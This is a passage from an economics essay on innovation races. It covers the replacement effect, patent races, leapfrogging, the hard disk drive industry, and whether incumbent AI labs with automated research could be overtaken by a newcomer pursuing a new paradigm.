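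Karp and Lee's argument about patience also applies to Redding's researchers, whose patents last for only one generation. Later generations use the discovery freely and keep the gains from improving it, so researchers have no reason to consider those gains. A lab that expects to exploit its own discovery for years has more reason to look for one. But it may have to fund research for a long time without knowing whether it will find anything, so it needs more patience than a firm that only has to adopt an existing technology.

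More recent work suggests that the bias towards mature technologies may be widespread. Ribeiro (2026), in *Growth with New and Old Technologies*, uses two centuries of American patents and finds that most contemporary patents build on technologies 50 to 100 years old. In his model, profit-seeking firms put too much research into mature technologies and so develop new ones too slowly. He calculates that correcting this could raise welfare by 7%. That figure depends on the model, because the patents alone don't show that firms research mature technologies too much. Those technologies may simply have more uses left to find.

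## Whether a profit-seeking leader adopts the new technology first

The producers in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model never compete, so an expert that stays with its old technology loses nothing when a novice adopts a better one. In a market, the novice would take some of the expert's customers, which gives a leader a reason to adopt the new technology first. But the new product may displace the one the leader already profits from, which gives it a reason to wait. Neither reason depends on skill, so both apply even to a leader that would be good at using the new technology.

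### The replacement effect

Kenneth Arrow described the reason to wait in 1962, in a separate paper from the one on learning by doing. Take an incumbent that earns 60 from its present product, and an innovation that would be worth 100 to any firm that owned it. The incumbent would gain only 40, because it would give up 60 to earn 100. An entrant has no profits to give up, so it would gain the full 100. If the innovation costs 50 to develop, the entrant will pay for it and the incumbent won't. (The numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates, except those for hard disk drives.)

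This weaker incentive is called the replacement effect. Even a patient incumbent faces it, because if the 60 and the 100 are the total value of all future profits, the incumbent still gains only 40.

The calculation assumes that the incumbent keeps its 60 if it does nothing, which is true only if nobody else can develop the innovation.

### Buying the technology to keep a rival out

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, consider an innovation that is certain to come, whoever pays for it. Suppose an incumbent that now earns 60 bids against an entrant for the patent. If the entrant wins, it earns 50, and competition cuts the incumbent's profit from its old product to 20. The entrant will therefore bid up to 50. The incumbent earns 100 if it wins, which is 80 more than if it loses, so it will bid up to 80. Its current profit of 60 doesn't affect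 its bid, because either 100 or 20 will replace it.

Let M be the incumbent's profit if it wins the patent, and let I and E be the profits of the incumbent and the entrant if the entrant wins. The incumbent outbids the entrant if

M − I > E

which is the same as

M > I + E

So the incumbent wins whenever entry would lower the industry's total profits. Entry usually does, because two competitors can't charge as much as a monopolist. The exception is an innovation so good that nobody would buy the old product. If the entrant got it, the incumbent would earn nothing (I = 0) and the entrant would earn 100 (E = 100), so both firms bid 100.

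A firm can pre-empt its rivals, meaning act early to keep them out, without adopting a new technology. Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of 60, and an innovation would add nothing to that profit but would let an entrant earn 25 and cut the incumbent's profit to 20. The incumbent would pay up to 40 for the patent, more than the entrant's 25, and could then leave it unused. Gilbert and Newbery's argument therefore explains why a leader keeps its position better than it explains why a leader would adopt a new technology.

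Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that Gilbert and Newbery implicitly assume firms can't sell patents. In the bidding example, the patent is worth 80 to the incumbent and 50 to the entrant, so both would gain if the entrant won it and sold it to the incumbent for 65. Salant concludes that an entrant that can develop the technology more cheaply than the incumbent always wins the patent race, because it can then sell the patent. The incumbent may still end up with the new technology, but it would have to buy it, and competition authorities would have to allow the sale.

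### When success is uncertain

Gilbert and Newbery argued informally that their result would still hold if the research were uncertain to succeed. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled this uncertainty and reached the opposite conclusion. Her incumbent invests less than its challenger and wins the patent less than half the time, so she thought lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery implied.

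A simplified version of the race shows where the two results part. Each firm funds a project that may fail. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. If neither succeeds, the incumbent goes on earning 60. The innovation is large, so the winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. Let p be the rival's chance of success. The value to each firm of its own success is then

incumbent: 40(1 − p) + 50p

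entrant: 100(1 − p) + 50p

The second term is the same for both firms. If the rival succeeds, either firm gets an even chance of 100 by succeeding too and nothing otherwise, and the incumbent loses its old profit either way. The firms differ only if the rival fails, because the incumbent would then have kept its 60 without innovating. Gilbert and Newbery assume that the innovation is certain to come, which in effect sets p to 1 and removes the replacement effect. In Reinganum's model the old profits last until one firm succeeds, so an incumbent that works harder tends to end them sooner.

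The size of the innovation also matters. Suppose the innovation is smaller, but if the entrant wins, the incumbent still earns 20 and the entrant 50. The table shows what each firm would pay to raise its own chance of success by ten percentage points.

| Rival's chance of success | Large innovation: incumbent | Large innovation: entrant | Smaller innovation: incumbent | Smaller innovation: entrant |
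|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

With the large innovation, the entrant has the stronger incentive as long as each firm thinks its rival is less than 100% likely to succeed. With the smaller one, the incumbent has the stronger incentive once that likelihood exceeds 40%. Uncertainty therefore reliably reverses Gilbert and Newbery's result only when the new product would drive the old one out of the market.

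### How a small head start can end a race

In these models each firm decides once how much to spend. But research often takes years, and a firm can give up when it sees that it is losing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies when a follower stays in the race and when it drops out.

In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on its experience, meaning the time it has spent on the research. Both firms lose money at first because their chances are low, and the prize is large enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms'. As a result, any head start, however small, decides the race. If both firms stayed in, the leader would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival, and it would stay in whatever the follower did. The follower, with less experience, would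 still expect a loss and would have to quit. Any money it had spent by then would be wasted, so it never starts.

The follower drops out even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that a follower needs some prospect of becoming the favourite to stay in a race, and that a good chance of winning isn't enough.

Luck can provide that prospect if the research has stages. Suppose that a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on a patentable design. A firm at the second stage spends 8 a year, has a 20% chance each year of winning a prize of 100, and discounts future income at 10% a year. If it is alone at that stage, its position is worth

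(0.2 × 100 − 8) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 40

and if both firms are there, each position is worth

(0.2 × 100 − 8) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 24

The first stage also costs 8 a year, and a firm's yearly chance of making the preliminary discovery rises with experience from 21% to at most 25%. Even the less experienced firm is willing to race for a position worth 40, because 21% of 40 is 8.4, which is more than the yearly cost. Once one firm has made the discovery, the other is racing for a position worth only 24. At most 25% of 24 is 6, which is less than the yearly cost, so the other firm gives up even if it is the more experienced of the two.

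A new paradigm plausibly begins with a discovery of this kind. Fudenberg and colleagues give the conceptual definition of a research programme as an example of a first stage. Experience searching for the idea improves a firm's chance of finding it, but doesn't protect the firm once someone else has found it.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A follower can also overtake if the leader can't see what it is doing. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, firms advance towards a discovery in steps and learn of each other's progress only at the end of each period. Suppose the prize is 100 and a firm can take one step each period for 5 or two for 15. A firm without a rival would always take one step at a time, because taking two costs more per step.

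A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up, since it can't draw level before the leader notices and responds. If it is only one step behind, both firms have to be unpredictable. A leader that always moved slowly to save money would let the follower catch up, but one that always hurried would drive the follower out and then have no need to hurry. When the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the leader hurries 57% of the time, while the follower gives up 89% of the time and hurries otherwise. The follower has only about a 5% chance of drawing level in that period.

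Competition is most wasteful when the firms are level. With six steps left, both hurry, and each spends 45 for an expected profit of only 5. A firm with no rival would spend 30 and make a profit of 70.

If firms could observe each other twice as often, a follower would have to be twice as close to stay in the race. With continuous observation, any lead would end the race, as in the first model. Fudenberg and colleagues call it leapfrogging whenever the follower passes the leader, even though both firms are pursuing the same technology.

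The leader's head start therefore protects it best when its rivals know exactly how far ahead it is. AI labs often don't know this, because a rival may develop a model well before releasing it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop and see each other's progress only after a lag. Its main question is whether the firms will slow down to let safety research keep up. In the model, a longer lag makes this harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. For example, if two labs have both slowed to a third of their top speed and each sees the other's progress six months late, a lab that secretly returned to full speed would be ahead by four months of full-speed work before its rival noticed.

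Secrecy helps the follower in the 1983 model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps whichever firm breaks away, including one that is already level or ahead. However, a firm earns nothing from a hidden capability until it deploys it. Their competition also has no end point, and a firm that falls behind still earns something from each improvement, so it has no reason to drop out as a firm in a patent race would.

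An entrant can also influence the leader by choosing when to enter. *Disruptive Timing* models firms that learn from their own experience while the technology also improves on its own. The entrant may do best by entering early or by waiting, depending on which will delay or prevent the leader's switch to the new technology.

### Followers that work harder

In the patent races above, a follower that can't become the favourite gives up. *An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) shows that a follower may instead work harder than the leader.

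The reason resembles the replacement effect. A leader with a large stock of knowledge will probably succeed soon anyway, so it gains less by succeeding today. If the race is already worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the follower, and the prize is 100, immediate success gains the leader 40 and the follower 80. The leader can therefore reduce its effort while its past work continues to contribute to its chance of success.

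Doraszelski's result differs from that of Fudenberg and colleagues partly because current research has a larger role in Doraszelski's model. In Fudenberg and colleagues' first model, current research helps only by adding to experience, so a follower can't make up for a late start. In Doraszelski's model, it also raises the chance of success directly. But the follower must still find it worthwhile to stay in the race, which is harder when the prize can't support two firms.

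Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for a follower to work harder. In one of their equilibria, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The follower adds no risk before then, because the danger depends only on the most capable system.

### Why laggards take more risk

*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) shows why a follower may prefer a risky approach to research while the leader prefers a safe one.

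Suppose the leader is 15 points ahead and uses a method that adds 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise. If the follower uses the same method and gets the same result, the gap stays at 15 and the follower never passes the leader. If the follower instead uses an unrelated method with the same odds and gain, it passes the leader whenever its own method works and the leader's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Even if the unrelated method worked only 20% of the time, the follower would pass the leader 10% of the time.

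A follower may therefore sensibly choose a method that is worse on average. This is a reason for caution about startups that bet on other paradigms, since they may have chosen their method as much because they are behind as for its merits. The leader, by contrast, would want to copy the follower's method if it could see it, because their results would then move together and its lead would be safe. The follower has less reason to gamble if second place is profitable, because it could lose that place if the gamble failed.

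Automated research might change how much risk firms take. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas, which can be closely related or very different. Distant combinations fail more often but produce more radical innovations. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so firms at first become more ambitious as they automate more research. But AI also helps their rivals, so a better product replaces each successful one sooner. Under some conditions, this second effect outweighs the first once automation passes a certain level, and firms return to safer, more incremental work.

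The result is purely theoretical, and a distant combination of ideas is not necessarily a new paradigm. But most older race models fix the value of the prize in advance. If all labs automate their research, the prize may shrink because another lab will replace the winner sooner. A lab that was the only one to automate would benefit from automation without facing faster rivals.

### Hard disk drives

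Hard disk makers provide the best evidence on how strong these incentives are. The industry changed the standard size of its disks several times, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Only about half of the firms that made one size went on to make the next, and those that did started about two years after the entrants. Clayton Christensen made the industry famous as an example of his "innovator's dilemma", and many researchers blamed the delays on the inertia of large organisations.

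Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tested three other explanations: incumbents may want to protect existing sales, may face different costs from entrants, or may hurry to pre-empt rivals. He studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a new drive could directly replace an old one. A trade publication, *DISK/TREND Reports*, recorded the industry's firms, prices and shipments each year.

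Igami worked in three steps, which his 2013 draft describes in detail. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes. He then used a model of competition to infer production costs and the profits firms could expect with different numbers of rivals. Finally, he estimated the cost of adopting the new technology from the firms' decisions, assuming those decisions made sense. He could then use these estimates to simulate the industry with one incentive removed at a time.

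In the draft's baseline simulation, the share of entrants that had adopted the new drives was on average 10.3 percentage points above the share of incumbents. The gap changed as follows:

| Simulation | Gap between entrants and incumbents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the effect on their old sales | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore the chance to pre-empt rivals | 16.5 |
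| Incumbents and entrants face the same adoption costs | 51.7 |

In the draft, protecting old sales therefore accounted for about half of the gap. The published paper estimates at least 57%. The desire to pre-empt rivals encouraged incumbents to adopt sooner, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies, but not enough for them to adopt before entrants. Incumbents also had lower adoption costs than entrants, and without that advantage hardly any of them would have adopted the new drives.

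The estimated cost was 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, but these figures are not directly comparable, because the entrant's includes the cost of entering the industry and an entrant could recover 4.00 by selling its business. Igami accepts that entrants may have been better at innovation itself. Even so, the estimates give little support to the idea that experience with the old drives made the new ones unattractive. Incumbents seem to have held back mainly because they were already selling the old drives.

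The timing of adoption reflects pre-emption. The estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, so another producer could expect little profit.

Everybody expected the smaller drives to come, so incumbents had little hope of keeping their old profits by waiting. The industry seemed to fit Gilbert and Newbery's argument except that no single firm could keep the others out by moving first. Igami tested whether this mattered by simulating a broad patent that allowed only the first adopters to make the new drives. When firms in the simulation knew the rule in advance, seven of the eleven incumbents adopted in 1981, and no entrant could follow. An incumbent's incentive to pre-empt therefore seems to depend on how well early adoption excludes rivals, as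 well as on whether the technology is coming.

The history of the Scottish firm Rodime shows how little protection there was. Rodime was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, and it patented the concept in 1986. In 1991 it announced it would file for bankruptcy and stop making drives, and in 1995 an appeals court ruled some of its patent claims invalid.

In his model, Igami removed incumbents' concern for their old sales by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could develop new ones. A real company could set up a separate unit in a similar way, but its owners would still bear the loss when the unit took sales from the parent, so they would have to want the new technology enough to accept that loss.

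The study is a limited guide to new paradigms. Igami assumes that firms foresaw demand and costs perfectly, so no firm in his model doubts that the new drives will sell. He also assumes that all firms making drives of a given size have the same production costs, which leaves out learning by doing. He could not calculate standard errors for the estimated adoption costs, so the precision of the simulated gaps is unknown.

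### Which result applies when

Each result holds under its own conditions, and several of them can hold at once.

| Conditions | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|
| The old profits will last unless the incumbent itself innovates | A newcomer would gain more than the incumbent (Arrow) |
| The technology is certain to come, the winner can exclude others, and entry would lower total profits | The incumbent (Gilbert and Newbery) |
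| As above, but firms can sell patents | Whichever firm develops technology most cheaply (Salant) |
| Success is uncertain and the new product would wipe out the old one | The entrant (Reinganum) |
| The prize can support only one firm, progress is visible, and only experience counts | Whichever firm is ahead, by any margin (Fudenberg and colleagues) |
| Progress is hidden, or the research has stages | The leader, but a close follower can still overtake (Fudenberg and colleagues) |
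| Current effort counts as well as experience, and the follower can afford to stay | The leader, though the follower may work harder (Doraszelski) |

An incumbent's incentive to adopt a new technology can change as the technology develops. When few people expect it to work, the incumbent can reasonably count on keeping its old profits, so newcomers have more to gain from adopting it. Once a rival's success looks likely, those profits are at risk whatever the incumbent does, and it may have good reason to spend heavily on a technology it had sensibly ignored. It then has to act before too many rivals have adopted the technology. Most of the hard disk makers that were still waiting after 1988 had waited too long.

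## What changes when the competitors are labs with automated research

In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, workers stay in their own country, firms share everything they learn with their neighbours, and nobody can buy the other country's industry. AI labs, by contrast, hire each other's engineers, keep many of their results secret, and can buy a competitor. The model's four conditions for leapfrogging therefore need reinterpreting before they apply to labs, especially the first, a large wage gap.

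### What replaces the wage gap

The leader in the 1993 model rejects the new technology because its workers already earn high wages with the old one. A lab's scarce input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run its models. Compute earns no wage, but it has an opportunity cost, because an hour of it spent on a new kind of model can't be used to serve paying customers or improve the present models.

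The best figures on how a lab divides its compute come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The table gives the split that Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (at most 44%) | $2.38 billion (at most 27%) |
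| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Before the prospectus appeared, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving compute in 2025. The total was fairly close to the $7.33 billion that the company later disclosed, which was more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

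Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. For each dollar of compute it used to serve customers, it earned about $1.14 in the first period and about $6.84 in the second. If one more dollar of compute would have earned about the same as the average, the revenue lost by diverting a dollar of compute from customers to an unproven method rose sixfold in a year. The averages may overstate that loss, because a lab short of compute would presumably turn away its least valuable customers first. But Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could probably have sold more.

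Anthropic kept two-thirds of its compute for its own use instead of selling it to customers. Its managers must have expected research to be worth at least as much as the sales they gave up. In such a lab, work on a new paradigm has to compete for compute with research on the present models as well as with customers.

Automation adds to the competition for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling roughly every month. A lab that has learned to turn compute directly into research on language models gives up more of that research when it moves compute elsewhere.

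To see how this can produce leapfrogging, suppose that a dollar of compute earns an incumbent $6 in its present uses, and that a newcomer can rent the same compute for $1. A new method that returned $3 per dollar would then attract the newcomer and not the incumbent, just as some new technologies attract only the low-wage country in the 1993 model. (All such calculations in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

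However, a country in that model can't rent more workers from abroad, but a lab can rent more compute. If the incumbent could also get a unit of compute for $1, it would accept any method that returned more than $1 on that unit. Its high opportunity cost therefore matters only while additional compute is hard to get. Anthropic linked its recent results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it pays more per unit for compute at short notice. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. A newcomer's advantage from this source might last a year or two after a promising method appears, which is much shorter than the period of high Dutch wages.

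Labs can't move some of their serving compute to research. They also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may not control that capacity well enough to use it for research. If it doesn't, serving customers on that capacity is no obstacle to a new paradigm, because the lab couldn't have used it for research anyway.

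The opportunity cost of staff is harder to measure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and over $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But moving a researcher to another project would not cost the company $6.6 million that year, because its existing models would keep selling. The loss would come later, if the next language model were worse or late.

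### The newcomer's dearer capital and smaller clusters

Low wages let the follower in the 1993 model undercut the leader from the first day. A new lab has no such advantage in the prices it pays. It rents the same chips as everyone else but without a large customer's discounts, and it needs investors to cover the rent.

Few newcomers could raise as much money as incumbents can. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its junior debt seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%, as thezvi reports. Selling shares could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Suppliers help too. A company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors in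 an unproven method will want a much higher expected return than 8.5%, because they may lose everything.

AMI Labs' 890 million euros would have paid for only about three weeks of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. Anthropic's spending had grown to nearly $10 billion by the third quarter and was rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

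Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money could therefore build a large cluster. It would need the cluster for experiments as well as for a final training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute on experiments. The first lab in a new paradigm can't skip some of these experiments by copying what worked for others, as a lab that is catching up can.

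The first condition is therefore much weaker for labs than for countries. A newcomer gives up less than an incumbent when it uses compute for a new method, but it has far less compute and pays more to raise the money to rent it. Whether the newcomer has an overall advantage depends on the cost of testing the method. If a few hundred million dollars is enough to show that a method works, the incumbent's advantage in capital hardly matters until the method has to be scaled up.

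### A leader that can pay for its own learning

The second condition is that the new technology must at first seem unproductive to experienced producers. A new AI paradigm will usually meet this condition, since it starts with no customers, few tools and few people who understand it. In the 1993 model, the low initial productivity keeps the leader from switching because learning is external to the firm. A lab's learning is largely internal, so it can treat the early losses as an investment, as patient producers do in Karp and Lee's model.

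A lab can also use both technologies at once. If Anthropic had put 5% of its research compute into another paradigm in the first half of 2026, it would have spent about $300 million in six months. At that rate, it would have taken less than two years to spend as much as AMI Labs raised, while 95% of its research continued as before.

The incumbent can also wait and buy the newcomer. The Dutch could not have bought Lancashire's cotton industry, but a lab with $131 billion could afford most startups. As with Salant's patents, both sides can gain from such a sale if competition authorities allow it, though the price will rise as the newcomer's method improves. But much of what the buyer wants is the knowledge of people who may leave. LeCun has already left one company over language models and might soon leave another that sold them.

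An incumbent that can fund, run or buy the new paradigm may still not do so, because it doubts the method will work or wants to protect sales of its current models. But the disadvantage of being a beginner again, which accounts for leapfrogging between countries in the models, should rarely stop a rich lab that is convinced the method will work.

The third condition is that experience with the old technology is of little use in the new one. In the 1993 model this concerns only skill, because labour is the sole input. A lab also has chips and cash, which keep their value in a new paradigm even if its research skill doesn't. The fourth condition, that the new technology eventually offers a substantial gain, is as hard to check in advance for labs as it was for countries.

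### Two paradigms and an automated incumbent

None of the four conditions involves automated research. An incumbent with automated research could improve too fast for any newcomer to pass, but that depends on how much room for improvement is left in the old paradigm.

Suppose that performance in the old paradigm can't exceed 100 points. The incumbent is at 80 and closes the remaining gap at a rate of 1 a year, so that after t years it has reached

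100 − 20 exp(−t)

The new paradigm has a ceiling of 200. The newcomer starts at 20 and closes its much larger gap at half the rate, so it has reached

200 − 180 exp(−t/2)

Setting the two equal and writing y for exp(−t/2) gives

y² − 9y + 5 = 0

which has the solution y = 0.595. The newcomer therefore overtakes after 1.04 years, when both are at about 93.

Now let automation make the incumbent five times faster within the old paradigm. Its term exp(−t) becomes exp(−5t).

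| Years | Incumbent | Incumbent with automated research | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 87.9 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 99.9 | 90.8 |
| 1.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 115.0 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 133.8 |

The newcomer now overtakes after 1.17 years, so a fivefold increase in research speed extends the incumbent's lead by about seven weeks. More speed would hardly help, because the newcomer passes the incumbent's ceiling of 100 after 2 ln 1.8, or 1.18, years. If the incumbent had stopped all research at the start, it would have kept its lead for 0.81 years.

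After six months the automated incumbent has only 1.6 points left to gain. Its research compute would then be of little use in the old paradigm, so the incumbent would lose little by moving it to the new one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical study of one lab, describes a related case in which the lab divides its compute between customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Once the lab has finished improving its models, it can use the freed compute to serve customers. If a second paradigm were available, the lab could also use that compute there. Automation may therefore make an incumbent switch sooner, by exhausting the old paradigm more quickly.

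### An incumbent that enters late

Suppose the incumbent does enter the new paradigm, after a delay of L years. It too starts at 20, so none of its old performance carries over, but its automated research makes it n times as fast as the newcomer. It has then reached

200 − 180 exp(−n(t − L)/2)

and it draws level when n(t − L) = t, which gives

t = nL / (n − 1)

An incumbent that enters a year after the newcomer and works five times as fast catches up 1.25 years after the newcomer started. If it works twice as fast, it catches up after two years, and if it works at the same speed, it never does. Nobody yet knows the speed ratio n for a real lab, because it depends on how well automated research works outside the paradigm in which the lab developed it.

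The formula assumes that the newcomer never gets any faster. But a newcomer that has just overtaken the leading lab can expect revenue, investors and applicants, and it can automate its own research. Suppose it matches the incumbent's speed from the moment it passes the old paradigm at 1.17 years. The incumbent then has to draw level before that moment, so it must enter no later than

L = 1.17 × (n − 1) / n

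| Incumbent's speed in the new paradigm (n) | Draws level if it enters after one year and the newcomer stays slow | Latest successful entry if the newcomer speeds up on overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Only by starting with the newcomer |
| 2 | 2.00 years | 0.59 years |
| 5 | 1.25 years | 0.94 years |
| 10 | 1.11 years | 1.06 years |

In every row, the incumbent is five times faster within the old paradigm. At n = 5, an incumbent that enters the new paradigm after about 0.94 years never catches up. The newcomer is still behind at that point, with 87 points to the incumbent's 99.8, so a lab that waited for proof that the new paradigm was better would enter too late.

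An incumbent that never catches up can still end up close behind. If it enters after exactly one year with n = 5, it is at 84 when the newcomer passes 100. A year later the newcomer is at about 192 and the incumbent at about 190. Both are close to the new ceiling, so the incumbent loses little by being second unless most customers want only the best model, or the newcomer uses its brief lead to start on a third paradigm.

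### How much depends on the ceiling

The most important assumption is that learning in the old paradigm has a ceiling. The next table varies that ceiling but keeps the incumbent's initial pace at 20 points a year without automation and 100 with it.

| Ceiling of the old paradigm | Overtaking without automation | Overtaking with fivefold automation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 years | 1.17 years |
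| 150 | 1.17 years | 2.48 years |
| 180 | 1.20 years | 4.26 years |
| None | 1.30 years | Never |

The old paradigm's ceiling decides the outcome when research is automated. Without automation it hardly matters, because the newcomer catches up before the incumbent has got far. But if the old paradigm has no ceiling and the incumbent keeps up a steady pace, automation that makes the incumbent about 40% faster is enough to keep the newcomer behind for good. A newcomer's chances against an automated incumbent therefore depend heavily on whether the old paradigm is close to exhausted, which is a question about language models more than about the newcomer's own technology.

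If the newcomer closes its gap at a rate of 0.25 a year instead of 0.5, perhaps because it can't afford enough compute, overtaking takes about 2.3 years whether or not the incumbent uses automation, which gives the incumbent far longer to notice and respond. The illustration also assumes that customers care only about performance and can compare a language model and its rival on one scale. A lab whose world models controlled robots well might take no customers from a chatbot.

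There is little evidence that AI capabilities are near a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites data in which capabilities rise by a nearly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, over many orders of magnitude. Each further gain takes more compute than the last, but the curve has not visibly flattened. Young relied on plateaus observed in factories, where a product's design is fixed. Labs keep changing their designs, and reasoning training may already have raised the ceiling for language models once.

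### Self-improvement that runs out

In the illustration, automation multiplies the incumbent's speed by a fixed amount. Many people expect a stronger effect, in which better AI speeds up research and that research produces better AI. This feedback loop could make the incumbent faster every month, but it would not by itself remove a ceiling.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models both forces together. Let x be research capability and X the limit of the current paradigm. Without feedback, progress slows in proportion to

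(1 − x/X)ᵝ

where β sets how quickly research gets harder. With β = 1 this is the same law as in the illustration. Feedback then multiplies progress by an amount that grows with x, at a rate g. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models only while this gain outweighs the growing difficulty:

g > β / (X − x)

As x approaches X, the right-hand side grows without bound, so it eventually exceeds any finite gain. With X = 1 and Burtsev's β of 2, for example, a gain of 4 sustains itself until capability is halfway to the limit, and a gain of 20 sustains itself until capability is nine-tenths of the way. Five times the gain takes the lab further and faster, but the lab still stops short of the same limit. Burtsev adds that a major architectural or scientific advance may extend the limit.

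His condition doesn't include the lab's overall research budget, so more compute or staff speeds up progress without making the loop self-sustaining. An incumbent may therefore be moving fast only because it has a large budget, and an outsider can't tell from a steep rise in benchmark scores whether its lead is self-reinforcing.

Burtsev also finds that a group of labs can have a self-sustaining loop of improvement when no single lab does. If each improvement at one of two labs leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, the total is 1.1. That is enough for progress to accelerate at both labs, while 0.7 is too little to sustain the loop at either one alone. These gains go to labs that can use each other's results, so a newcomer working on a different paradigm would probably receive fewer of them. That puts it at a disadvantage while the old paradigm can still be improved.

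### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without additional people or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. A 1% rise in efficiency may make the next ideas harder or easier to find, and it gives researchers better AI to work with. If these two effects together raise the pace of improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates on its own. If the total is below 1%, growth gradually slows unless the lab adds people or compute.

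To compare this condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added around 6.5 points to the score, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, so one more point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

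Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a later model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop did not sustain itself over that period, but they think it has been getting stronger.

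The conclusion is sensitive to the first term, the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for training as a whole. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the observed 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold since labs began running so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, but it gives little support to the claim that one has already put the leading labs out of reach.

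Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be brief. Some algorithms are already close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs on a lab's chips is 50% efficient, for example, research can at most double its efficiency. One slow step can also hold back the rest. If training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes the first almost free, the total cost falls by about half and stays there until someone improves the second. They call these brief accelerations growth spurts. A growth spurt in the old paradigm would resemble the automated incumbent's first six months in the illustration.

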